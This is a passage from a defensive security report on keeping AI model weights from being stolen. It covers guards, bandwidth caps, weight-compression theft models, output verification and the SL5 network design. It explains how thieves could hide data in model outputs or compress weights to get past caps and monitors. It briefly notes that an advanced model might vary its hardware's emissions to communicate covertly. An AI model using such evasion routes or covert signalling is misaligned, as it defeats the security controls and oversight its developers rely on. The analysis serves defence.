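| Report with 100 free word choices | 100 | 3 | 800,000 | 80 billion |
| One-megapixel colour image | 3 million | 1 | 27 | 2.7 million |

A guard can blur or recompress images to destroy data hidden in the least significant bits, but an attacker can use a method that survives this and carries less data. According to *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions*, there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data, so a system that handles complex files can reduce the rate of theft but is unlikely to eliminate it. The paper also warns against relying on filters that search for forbidden words, because a deliberate thief can easily avoid those words.

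The outputs of AI models are especially hard for a guard to check. A language model can give many good answers to the same question, so the guard has no correct version to compare an answer with. Researchers also export lists of numbers, such as the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, and the last digits of each number could contain hidden data. The hardest file to check is a small model that a researcher wants to share. Nearly any sequence of numbers is a valid set of weights, so the guard can check the file's layout but can't detect whether it also contains part of a larger model.

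Guards are also expensive. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* expects a cross-domain solution to cost much more to run securely than other systems of similar size, because each one needs specialist staff and rules written for its particular data. It therefore suggests first asking whether the organisation can change how it works and transfer less. For a research group, this might mean exporting a dozen scores a day and keeping the detailed results inside the network.

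### Two diodes with a guard

When two opposed diodes connect a pair of networks, the inbound path typically has malware checks and the outbound path has a guard against leaks. Some designers put the guard in its own zone between two diodes that face the same way, an arrangement engineers call a diode sandwich. One diode leads into the zone from the high side, and the other leads out to the low side.

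The diodes make it much harder to tamper with the guard or get around it. An attacker cannot use the same connection to break in and take data out, a benefit that GCSB emphasises. In a sandwich, the guard also cannot send anything back to the high side.

But the whole arrangement is not one-way like a diode, because malware on the high side can receive instructions through the inward path and send out anything the guard fails to recognise. The guard also depends on software and rules, which are far more complicated than a diode's missing return fibre.

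Acknowledgements sent over the return path can also leak data. Operators may want the high side to report which imported files arrived safely, so that the low side can resend the rest. If the high side receives 1,000 files a day and returns one bit for each, malware can falsify those reports to send out 1,000 bits a day. At that rate, malware would take about six hours to send out the key and 219 years to send out the code. Sending one report a day in a fixed format is therefore reasonable for a network that holds only weights and code, but risky if malware can also read the key.

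### Trusted research environments

Files that a guard cannot assess need a human reviewer. Health researchers and statisticians have experience of this because they often work with personal records that must not leave a secure system. They analyse the records inside a trusted research environment (TRE) and can take out only approved results. In Britain, for example, the Office for National Statistics and the National Health Service in Scotland run TREs.

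*Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (Arenas, Atkins and colleagues, 2019) proposes a general design that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science, worked on with several universities. The design has five tiers of sensitivity, numbered 0 to 4, and a separate environment for each stage of a project. Before analysis begins, the lead researcher and a representative of the data's supplier must agree on a tier. From Tier 2 upwards, an independent referee also takes part. If they go ahead without agreeing, the highest tier that anyone proposed applies.

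Results go through the same process. The team treats them as new data and classifies them again, because an average over thousands of patients may be harmless while a list of likely diagnoses may be more sensitive than the original records. The referee can also review code and data as they enter or leave.

Operators have since developed a common specification, SATRE (Standard Architecture for Trusted Research Environments), against which they can assess their own systems. Its rules suggest the following procedure for a researcher who wants to take out a table of results:

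1. At the start of the project, the team states what kinds of output it expects to produce.
2. The researcher prepares the smallest table that will convey the result and submits it for release. Copying it out through the clipboard is not possible.
3. An output checker looks for anything that could reveal protected data, using a documented procedure and statistical rules.
4. Everyone whose approval is required gives it, sometimes including a person from outside the project.
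5. Someone with specific permission from the data's owner releases the table.

Operators often call the holding area for such files an airlock. HDR UK's *SAFE Outputs*, a set of requirements for health data, asks providers to automate checking and release through an airlock where possible, and to let researchers appeal against decisions. SATRE's *Data management* accepts automated help with common outputs but describes a system with no human reviewer as unlikely to be appropriate.

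SATRE requires the operator to have a written policy for outputs that are hard to check by hand, such as binary files. The policy may be to refuse to release them. In 2019, Arenas and colleagues knew of no guidelines for checking the outputs of complex machine learning methods. Version 2.0 of SATRE adds controls on AI outputs, and DARE UK's *Standardised Architecture for Trusted Research Environments (SATRE)* lists four projects that will try out this version in working environments.

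An AI company could adopt the same structure, but TREs mainly guard against honest researchers who reveal too much by mistake, whereas the company also has to expect deliberate theft. Weights that a state wants to steal would belong in Tier 4, where Arenas and colleagues consider hostile infiltration of the project team a significant risk. They advise everyone involved in a project to reconsider whether to go ahead if any of them suspects that its data may belong in that tier.

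The company's researchers also have to read the code they work on, and SATRE acknowledges that an operator cannot prevent every photograph of a screen. Someone who photographed 50 lines every 10 seconds could capture all 250,000 lines of training code in 14 hours. Photographing a terabyte of weights as text would take more than 300 years.

SATRE also allows a stricter arrangement, in which researchers never see the data. They submit a program, the environment runs it, and only checked results come back. This resembles the narrow interface that RAND suggests for model weights. It protects training code much less, because the researchers who write the code need to see it.

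### Delays, workload and mistakes

Review slows research down, but few measurements of the delay have been published, and SATRE's rules on outputs set neither a deadline for reviewers nor an acceptable error rate. As a hypothetical example, if 50 researchers each submit four outputs a week and each review takes 20 minutes, reviewing takes 67 hours a week, nearly two full-time jobs. If they each submit four a day, as people who run many small experiments easily might, the company needs about nine reviewers who understand the work well enough to judge it, and people with that knowledge would probably prefer to do research.

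Delays can also weaken security. Arenas and colleagues describe "workaround breach", in which well-meaning researchers evade a rule that gets in their way, for example by copying a dataset to their own device. They argue that classifying data too strictly increases this risk, because people stop taking the rules seriously. They therefore aim to make the secure environment pleasant enough that researchers choose to use it. A company could apply the same idea by having a guard pass simple scores automatically and send only unusual files to human reviewers.

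*Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* describes people as unreliable at spotting hidden content without technical help, and says they can get worse as files become longer or more frequent. It gives no error rates, but even a very poor reviewer can be useful against the theft of a large file. Suppose a reviewer has only a 1 percent chance of noticing hidden data in any one file. An attacker who smuggles out a terabyte of weights in 1,000 files would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of escaping notice (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). The training code fits in a single file, so it would get through 99 percent of the time.

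The calculation assumes that each review is an independent chance to catch the thief. But a hiding method that fools a reviewer once will probably do so again, so the weights are less safe than calculated. Limiting each file to 100 kilobytes would help protect the code, because the attacker would then need at least 100 files and, if the reviews were independent, would escape notice only 37 percent of the time.

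## Capping outbound bandwidth to protect model weights

An outbound bandwidth cap is a fixed limit on how much data can leave a protected system per unit of time. Guards and reviewers must recognise stolen data to stop a theft, but a cap works even if nobody does. Model weights fill terabytes, while most of what people need from the system that holds them, such as answers, test scores and short reports, is small. A company can therefore set the limit high enough for useful outputs but low enough that copying the weights out would take months or years.

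If an outbound link carries at most 3 gigabytes (GB) a day, a thief can take at most 3 GB a day over it, whatever the method. This holds only while the attacker cannot change the cap. The cap also limits only the link it applies to, so someone could still take data over an uncapped link or carry it out on a drive.

### Sizing a cap

Rearranging the formula for how long a theft takes gives the size of the cap:

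**cap = size / time**

A model with a trillion weights stored at 16 bits each fills 2 TB. Stealing it through a connection capped at about 254 kbit/s would take two years. The cap allows 2.7 GB of outbound data a day, or 2.7 MB for each of 1,000 researchers, which is plenty for text and a few charts but not for datasets or video. It would barely delay a theft of training code.

The thief may also shrink the weights before sending them. If the file shrinks 16-fold, to 125 GB, the cap has to fall to about 16 kbit/s for the theft to still take two years. Each of the 1,000 researchers can then send 171 kilobytes a day, or about 28,000 words. They could still exchange text, but one 1.5 MB image would use up the daily allowance of nine people.

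The choice of two years is a judgement about when a stolen model stops being worth having. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes thefts by speed. A fast theft finishes before anyone can intervene, one that takes days or weeks gives the security team a chance to respond, and one that takes months or years may leave the thief with an outdated model. Being outdated reduces a model's commercial value more than its potential for misuse, because a model that could help someone build a biological weapon can still do so after its developer has released better ones.

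The cap also has to cover the combined traffic from all exits. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who steals the weights quickly by taking a ten-thousandth of them from each of 10,000 servers. If each server had its own 254 kbit/s cap, the attacker could take 2 TB in under two hours. Spreading a model across several companies' data centres creates the same problem on a larger scale, because a thief could take a different part from each.

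A cap that suits a research network would shut down a public service, which needs far more bandwidth. Sending 1 TB of text a day takes an average of 93 Mbit/s, which is 365 times the cap that would make stealing 2 TB of weights take two years. A cap high enough for the service would delay theft very little. At 93 Mbit/s, the same weights could leave in two days, or in three hours if they were first shrunk 16-fold.

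### Anthropic's egress control

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", or limits on outbound bandwidth, which the company introduced with the release of the model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They were among more than 100 new security controls. Most of the others followed established practice, but the company considered the bandwidth limits more unusual and experimental.

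Capping outbound bandwidth helped Anthropic detect and respond to attacks even before the limits were tight, because engineers had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why before they could set any limit. Security systems can also block traffic when bandwidth use looks unusual. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become so low that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed.

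That aim is more modest than a two-year cap, since it relies on somebody noticing, but it is much easier to meet. If a security team could count on finding an intruder within 30 days, a cap of about 6 Mbit/s, 24 times looser than the two-year cap, would be enough to protect 2 TB of uncompressed weights.

Outsiders cannot easily judge Anthropic's progress in limiting outbound bandwidth. Its February 2026 risk report put egress controls first in a list of ten notable measures and said they made the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, but it gave no rate. The next report, in August, kept the control on the list but redacted caveats on six of the ten measures without identifying which six, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary. Publishing the limit would show an attacker how slowly to work, but without it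 nobody outside the company can calculate how long a theft would take.

Anthropic has consistently excluded two groups from the attackers these protections are meant to stop: states that target the company with new methods, and insiders with standing access to systems that process the weights. A bandwidth cap would also slow both groups, unless they could turn it off.

The company also described the control as a step towards air-gapped networks, in case the weights eventually needed them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that in May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and planned to deploy inference systems (the servers that run models to answer requests) in isolated environments "in the near future".

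### Could a thief use the whole cap?

The two-day figure for a public service assumes that the thief fills the entire link with stolen data. Critics point out that this would leave no capacity for sending answers to customers, and that the company would probably notice a two-day outage even without a monitoring system.

People who favour caps agree that such a theft is unlikely, but they want a limit that holds even when the monitors miss something. The result can be scaled to a better estimate of how much an attacker could take unnoticed. For example, if it is 10 percent of the traffic, two days become 20. A cap is also simple enough to check. A software version should need fewer than 200 lines of code, and a physically slow link needs none, which is one attraction of the hardware cap in the draft SL5 standard.

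The critics' argument also depends on the link being full, but most links have spare capacity for busy hours. Suppose the service averages 93 Mbit/s but needs twice that at its peak, so the company sets the cap at 186 Mbit/s. Customers then use half of the 2 TB that can leave each day, and a thief could take the other half without displacing any of their answers.

Limiting the daily total as well as the speed removes most of this slack. Common rate limiters can allow short bursts while enforcing a fixed allowance over a longer period. An allowance of 1.1 TB a day leaves the thief 100 GB a day, so the theft takes 20 days, or only 30 hours if the thief first shrinks the weights 16-fold.

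### A thief who stays within normal traffic

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, modelled a thief who avoids disrupting the service at all. This thief has already broken into an inference server and can read the decrypted weights, but cannot carry out a drive. The company checks that all outgoing data has the expected format. Stolen data therefore has to leave inside answers to accounts that the thief controls. The time this takes, in days, is:

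**T = M × c / (E × N × s)**

| Factor | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Size of the weights | 28.8 trillion bits (3.6 TB) | 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits, a rough stand-in for GPT-4 |
| c | Fraction of that size left after compression | 1/32 | An extreme level, chosen to stress the method |
| E | Output per user per day | 240,000 bits for text | Ten pages of 500 words |
| N | Accounts the thief controls | At most 200,000 | 0.2 percent of 100 million daily users; more would be easy to detect |
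| s | Share of the output that can carry stolen data | At most 0.1 | Published results for text, applied to all kinds of output |

If the company has a fixed chance p of detecting the thief each day, a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. Brown and colleagues set p at 0.1 percent.

In the text-only case, the thief can extract 4.8 billion bits, or 600 MB, a day. Stealing the uncompressed weights takes 6,000 days, more than 16 years, and the thief has a 0.2 percent chance of finishing undetected. Compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size shortens the theft to 188 days and raises that chance to 83 percent. The table extends the calculation to the other kinds of service, with N and s at their upper limits.

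| Average user's daily output | Time, uncompressed | Chance of success | Time at 1/32 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.4 hours | over 99.9% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | over 99.9% | 7 minutes | over 99.9% |

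One image per user speeds up the theft 51-fold, more than the compression does. Brown and colleagues suggest a remedy that doesn't require tightening the cap on the whole service. A company could keep the language model on a server physically separate from those that produce images, voice and video, so that only text has to leave the language model's server.

A service with 100 million such users sends out 3 TB of text a day, and this thief needs only one five-thousandth of it, so a cap on the service's total output would not slow the theft. The number of accounts matters much more. With 2,000 accounts instead of 200,000, stealing even the compressed weights would take 51 years. Checking customers' identities may therefore protect a public service better than limiting its bandwidth.

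The chance of success depends heavily on the detection rate, which Brown and colleagues call highly situational. At 1 percent a day, the chance of stealing compressed weights in the text-only case would drop from 83 to 15 percent. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that keeping the rate fixed however much the thief sends is a limitation. The fastest thefts in the table are probably the least realistic, because someone running 200,000 accounts and altering their answers would surely attract more attention than someone running 200.

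### How far weights can shrink

Compressing a model to 1/32 of its size leaves half a bit per weight, far less than developers normally use. Companies commonly compress their models two- to fourfold, but the compressed models have to run quickly and well for customers. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with further training, at a small fraction of the cost of training a model from scratch.

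Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have 1.5 and 7 billion weights. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, on which someone guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Size compared with 16 bits | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 1/8 | 55.5 |
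| | 1.15 | 1/14 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 1/28 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 1/5 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 1/7 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 1/11 | 48.5 |

The smaller model gave the best result, at 1.15 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is nearer 14-fold. The model's score fell by 1.6 points. The repair used a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the 7 trillion in the original training. A model with random weights scored no better than chance after the same repair, so the ability must have come from the stolen weights, not the repair.

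The exam score understates the damage. The model's error in predicting ordinary web text, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about a third. At 0.58 bits, close to the level assumed in the theft calculation, the model lost a quarter of its lead over guessing. The 83 percent chance is therefore the chance of stealing a noticeably worse model.

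Qwen2-7B did even worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits, which was nearly half its lead over random guessing. But its repair used only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of the number used for the smaller model, so the comparison cannot show whether larger models are harder to compress or just need more repair.

Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress. Their most striking evidence is that they compressed Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion weights, 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight. They measured only how far the compressed weights differed from the originals, because they lacked the resources to test whether the model still worked. Small errors in the weights can build up as data passes through a model's layers, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't establish that anyone could steal a working model compressed this far.

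Sixteen-fold compression is therefore a sensible planning figure, though the evidence for it comes from one very small model. At that level, in the text-only calculation, the theft would take 375 days and have a 69 percent chance of success. The figure applies to weights stored at 16 bits. If a company already stores its model at 4 bits per weight, the thief can compress it only another fourfold. In either case, a trillion weights at one bit each fill 125 GB.

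### Changing the weights themselves

A company might make its weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained a small model further to do this, and its compressed version then took up 3 to 10 percent more space. In the text-only case, that would add at most 19 days to the 188 days.

In the "moving target" defence, which Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023, the company regularly converts the weights into a different but equivalent form. The model behaves exactly as before, but pieces stolen before and after a conversion no longer fit together. The defence failed on its own, because an attacker can convert the pieces back into a common form. In a test on one layer, the stolen piece was working again after a few dozen steps of training, though recovering all the layers at once proved much harder. Adding noise to the weights made the attacker's conversion less accurate, but it reduced MMLU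 performance by 6 percent, and a skilled attacker could filter out the noise.

Brown and colleagues were most hopeful about forensic watermarks, which are hidden marks in the weights that record when and where a copy was used. Adding a 128-bit mark to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single chip. They could still read the whole mark after further training on 1.2 million tokens.

A watermark lets an owner who finds a stolen model prove where it came from, pursue the thief in court and identify the data centre that leaked, but it doesn't prevent the theft. The owner has to examine the weights to read the watermark, so it is of little use against a state that runs the model in secret. The durability test was also mild. Repairing the compressed Qwen2-1.5B took about 800 times as much training as the test used, and heavy compression might damage the watermark as well. The team did not test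 deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

### Compressing the service's answers

A company can also lower the cap on a public service by sending the same answers in fewer bits. The protected side compresses each answer, and a computer on the other side of the cap expands it before sending it to the customer. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to do this using a smaller, less valuable model that both sides hold.

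Lossless compression shrinks text in a way that allows the exact original to be restored. The common program gzip reduces text to about a third of its size. A language model allows much better compression because it can predict most of the text, and predictable words can be encoded in fewer bits. Earlier researchers had compressed text such as Wikipedia articles to about a tenth of its original size. Rinberg and colleagues halved the size of compressed chatbot answers again by adding small modules, each tuned to one subject.

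Compressing the output further requires changing the text. If the large model first restates its answer briefly, the result can be compressed to about 3 percent of the original size. This did not reduce accuracy on the coding and mathematics benchmarks the team used, which have clear right answers, but it might work less well for poems or contracts, where the exact wording matters.

The most extreme method sends only yes-or-no answers, with no text. The small model attempts the problem and generates ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The large model answers them, and the small model revises its work. The protected side can run its own copy of the small model to work out the questions, so only the ten answers cross the capped connection, at one bit each.

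The table applies these ratios to the service that sends 1 TB of text a day.

| Method | Compressed size | Cap needed | Time for 2 TB to leave | Time for 125 GB to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 93 Mbit/s | 2 days | 3 hours |
| gzip | 0.33 | 31 Mbit/s | 6 days | 9 hours |
| Lossless, with a language model | 0.1 | 9.3 Mbit/s | 20 days | 30 hours |
| Brief rewriting | 0.03 | 2.8 Mbit/s | 67 days | 4 days |
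| Ten questions, weakest result | 0.004 | 370 kbit/s | 500 days | 31 days |
| Ten questions, strongest result | 0.0006 | 56 kbit/s | 9 years | 208 days |

The saving is slightly larger than the last two rows show, because Rinberg and colleagues counted an uncompressed answer at 17 bits per token, which is less than it takes up as plain text.

Quality is a bigger problem for the question method. Rinberg and colleagues tested the small model on problems that it had got wrong and the large model could solve. After asking ten questions, the small model solved 23 to 72 percent of them on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones, though the 72 percent comes from only 12 problems. Much of the gain came from the small model's extra thinking rather than the large model's answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, it solved 23 percent with the large model's help and 19 percent when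 it answered its own questions. On a set of only 34 competition mathematics problems, it solved 7 percent with help and 11 percent alone. Customers who pay for a frontier model would often receive answers close in quality to the small model's own.

Rinberg and colleagues therefore suggest trying the questions first, then rewriting the answer if the result isn't good enough, and using lossless compression as a last resort. That last step would determine the size of the cap. If a fifth of the answers need lossless compression to a tenth of their size, they alone would take up 2 percent of the original volume. Even if the rest took no space, a cap that allowed for this would let an attacker take 2 TB of weights in 100 days, or 125 GB in six.

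### Checking that answers match the model

Verification lets a company restrict what a thief can do with the traffic the bandwidth cap allows, without changing the cap. Rinberg and colleagues observed in 2025 that a thief can smuggle data out in a model's answers only if those answers differ from what the model would otherwise have produced.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks one using pseudorandom numbers. These look random but follow entirely from a starting value, the seed. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the choice. A separate verification server repeats it for every token in an answer and compares the results with the original tokens.

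Even an honest server will not match perfectly, because tiny rounding differences between machines sometimes change which token is picked when the choice is close. The verifier therefore estimates how likely an honest server would have been to pick each token, and flags answers that are too improbable. To avoid being flagged, a thief can exploit only the small differences that also occur between honest machines, and Rinberg and colleagues proved limits on how much information those differences can carry.

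Tests of the method used open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On the largest, a version of Qwen, a thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the information in the traffic, while the verifier raised false alarms in fewer than 1 percent of cases. This slows a theft at least 200-fold. For a 1 TB model on a service with about 1 TB of traffic a day, the time needed rises from around one day to more than 200. Shrinking the weights 16-fold would cut this to about 13 days, which is still long enough for a security team to act.

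The gains from verification and text compression probably do not multiply. Both work because most of an answer is predictable, so a service that has already compressed its text to a tenth of its size may gain much less than another factor of 200 from verification.

Verifying an answer takes less computing time than producing it, because the verifier can process the finished answer all at once instead of token by token. This is typically three to ten times faster, so checking every answer would add very roughly 10 to 33 percent to the computing needed. Cryptographic proofs that a server ran the right model would require less trust, but for models the size of LLaMA 2, released in 2023, they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

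The verification server must be out of the attacker's reach, so Rinberg and colleagues propose running it on isolated hardware with its own software. The server needs a copy of the weights, so the company has one more machine to protect. If it checks answers only after they are sent, it can raise an alarm but cannot recover leaked data. It also cannot catch a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour, because the model's answers would match the server's own.

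Anthropic, which employs one of the paper's authors, has begun to use a related technique. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported in October 2026 that a prototype was running on production inference and checking that outputs came from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began to sign all its internal token traffic cryptographically, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. The prototype was intended to detect attackers who modify Anthropic's models, rather than those who steal them. A system meant to limit theft must also verify how tokens were chosen, because a thief can interfere with that choice while keeping the answer consistent with the right weights.

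## Network designs for model weights at the highest security level

A bandwidth cap protects model weights only if the weights have no other way out and an attacker cannot change the cap. A company that wants to meet those conditions against the most capable states has to plan the whole site around the weights, including the rooms, staff and chips. Two designs published in 2026 attempt this. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard is for researchers who are still changing a model, while RAND's secure inference data centre is for people who only need answers from a finished one.

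### An air-gapped network with enclaves inside it

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit project that began in March 2025. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. It has working groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Version 0.1 of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026. Like the overlay for supercomputers, it adapts NIST's general security controls, but covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. In July, NIST (2026) put it on the agenda of a workshop on AI data centres.

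The draft is mainly for a company whose models are close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to gain more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them, so their network has no public service. This removes the biggest obstacle to a tight cap, the volume of answers customers need.

The design has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, is air-gapped from all outside networks, and researchers write code and run experiments there. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, which hold the models the company considers most sensitive and the systems that need access to the weights. These systems are used for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability work (the study of what happens inside a model).

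| | SL5 Network outside the enclaves | Weight enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Several sites, joined by encrypted links | One site per enclave |
| Connections | None to outside networks | Only to the surrounding SL5 Network; none directly to another enclave |
| Outbound limit | None specified | A cap enforced by hardware |
| Software | Unreviewed code may run in confined environments | Only tested and signed code |
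| Interactive coding | Allowed | Banned |

All of this equipment, including researchers' own terminals, must be in "Red Zones", rooms built to the ICD 705 rules for handling intelligence. These rooms may not contain wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Racks that process the weights also need metal enclosures that cut radio signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their power. Thiergart and colleagues mention that an advanced AI model might create such signals deliberately, varying its hardware's emissions to communicate.

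The draft uses the term "air-gapped" loosely for both layers. Code enters an enclave and answers leave it over a network, so an enclave has a capped two-way connection inside a larger air gap. The outer layer can include an office in San Francisco and a data centre in another state, so its separation from outside networks depends on encryption wherever an outsider could tap the cable.

Traffic on every link between sites passes through two encryptors from different suppliers, one after the other, so an attacker has to defeat both to read it. If the chance of defeating each one were 5 percent and the two were independent, the chance of defeating both would be 1 in 400. Using different suppliers makes independence more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since two products can share a chip or a software library.

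Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, even when encrypted, must also run through hardened, alarmed conduit. This is practical between neighbouring buildings but hardly so across a country. The draft does not make clear how the rule applies to an answer sent from an enclave to a distant office.

### A training job

The draft's rules imply the following path for a researcher who wants to train a model in an enclave:

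1. The researcher writes the training program on the SL5 Network and tries it out on a less sensitive model.
2. Training data from outside goes to a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems. Automatic filters look for malicious content, including examples meant to corrupt the model, and people review what the filters flag.
3. The company tests the program, signs it and sends it into the enclave. The chips there refuse to run unsigned code.
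4. The job runs. Measurements of its progress leave through the capped connection.
5. If the job fails, the researcher corrects the program outside, and the company tests and signs it again.

Progress measurements take up little of the cap. If the enclave's cap were 254 kbit/s, stealing 2 TB of weights would take two years. A job that reports 1,000 four-byte measurements every ten seconds would use 3.2 kbit/s, just over 1 percent of that cap.

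Interpretability work needs far more data. If the model has 100 layers and each produces 16,000 two-byte numbers per token, recording one token takes 3.2 MB. The cap allows 2.7 GB to leave the enclave each day, enough for about 850 tokens, or a page or two of text. Researchers therefore have to send their analysis programs into the enclave and take out only the conclusions.

The ban on interactive coding is probably the hardest rule to work under. Every new tool for diagnosing a fault would have to be tested and signed before use, while thousands of expensive chips might sit idle.

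### An inference request

A researcher, or an AI agent doing research, sends an inference request from the SL5 Network. The prompt enters the enclave, and the model's answer leaves through the capped connection. A 500-word answer is about 3 kilobytes, so the 254 kbit/s cap allows around 900,000 of them a day.

Models often write out long reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning is 20 times as long as the answer and both leave the enclave, the daily number falls to about 43,000. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the reasoning before the answer leaves, and saving bandwidth in other ways, such as sending totals instead of individual results. The most capable model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, and a weaker model outside the enclave could write the code and run the experiment.

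These savings may not be enough for automated research. A cap that allows a thousand human researchers 900 answers each a day would allow 100,000 AI agents only nine each. The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need, and the draft requires other controls where they aren't. The draft also lets each company set the cap and lists suitable thresholds among its open questions.

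### A checkpoint transfer

Sending a 2 TB checkpoint from one enclave to another through the capped connection would take two years, so the company's staff have to copy it to an encrypted drive, carry it to the other site and load it there. Operations on the weights may require prior approval from two people, at least one with the highest of the draft's five clearance levels. The draft requires "appropriate physical safeguards" during the move but leaves the details to the company.

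Carrying a 2 TB drive on a 12-hour journey moves data at an average of 370 Mbit/s, nearly 1,500 times the cap of 254 kbit/s. A thief who stole the drive would get around the cap and need only the key, and a 256-bit key can leave the enclave in about a millisecond even at the capped rate. The drive is safe only if no program in the enclave can read the key, which is one reason the draft calls for keys to be stored inside the AI chips themselves.

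### Training across several sites

Drives work for transferring an occasional checkpoint, but training across several sites requires much more frequent exchanges. In the usual method, each group of chips calculates how the weights should change, and all groups combine their results before the next step. If two sites each had to send a 2 TB update every ten seconds, the link between them would need to carry 1.6 Tbit/s in each direction, over six million times the cap.

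The draft bans direct network links between enclaves because the links would be so fast that someone who tapped the cable and defeated both encryptors could copy the whole model in ten seconds. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the most capable states, even with several encryptors in a row, and they invite evidence either way. They acknowledge that if nobody can, training across sites may be infeasible or require very different methods.

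One method they speculatively suggest is reinforcement learning in which sites exchange updates on drives once a day. At one step every ten seconds, each site would take 8,640 steps between exchanges. The sites' copies of the model would diverge in that time, and combining them would probably work less well than combining them after every step.

Reinforcement learning may tolerate this better than other training because much of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts at problems. One site could train while the others generate attempts and send them back as text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes, so even the capped connection could carry 68,000 a day from each enclave. The updated weights would still have to travel by drive, so the attempts would come from a version of the model at least a day old. Experiments are needed to determine whether a frontier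 model can learn well from such stale attempts.

A company can avoid the problem by keeping the whole training run at one site, but then it needs enough chips, power and cooling there. This could put it at a disadvantage against rivals that link several data centres, and is likely to be the strongest commercial argument against the current draft.

### Chips that keep weights encrypted

The bandwidth cap does not stop someone who enters the building and attaches a probe to a machine. Anthropic explains in a joint paper on confidential inference that inference needs direct access to the weights. In an ordinary server, an attacker can therefore read them in the memory of the host computer that feeds the AI chips and on the cables between chips.

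The draft therefore wants weights to stay encrypted everywhere except inside the accelerator, the chip that does the AI calculations. It requires five protections:

- **Identity and keys.** Each accelerator has a secret identity key from the factory and a key store that the host cannot read. It can sign a statement of what firmware it is running, a process called attestation, so that the owner can check it before sending data.
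- **Memory isolation.** The accelerator itself, and not the host, decides which parts of its memory the host may read.
- **Encrypted links.** Data stays encrypted on the connections between accelerators.
- **Code checks.** The accelerator runs only signed firmware and programs.
- **Tamper protection.** The chip detects physical attacks and may erase its secrets in response.

Nvidia's H100 accelerators encrypt their connection to the host, but not their main memory or their links to other accelerators. The next generation, Blackwell, adds encryption for both, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).

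However, both generations depend on their host. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that the H100's protection relies on a trusted environment in the host's main processor, and Thiergart and colleagues say that memory isolation and code checks in Blackwell do too. An attacker who breaks the main processor's protection can therefore undermine the accelerator's.

Physical attacks are the other large gap. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that chip makers have favoured low overhead over physical resistance and rely on cloud companies to guard the hardware. An enclave's guards and locked rooms can partly make up for this, but the protection then depends on the staff who work in those rooms, and tamper-resistant chips should protect against insiders too.

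Signed code still allows a subtler attack, which the draft calls a composition attack. Suppose one approved program copies a block of memory and another sends results to the host. Each is harmless in its normal sequence, but a compromised host could run one right after the other and export the weights. The accelerator could prevent this by accepting programs only in an approved order. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does this and also removes the need to trust the host's processor. Alternatively, engineers could merge many small operations into a few large programs and verify that no combination of them leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether either approach is practical for training and interpretability.

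Encryption on the chips reduces performance less than one might expect. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads with and without protection on a machine with eight B200 accelerators.

| Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Inference on four accelerators, well configured | about 1.5% |
| Inference on eight accelerators, well configured | about 3% |
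| Inference with unsuitable software settings | 30 to 40% |
| Training on eight accelerators | 10 to 13% |

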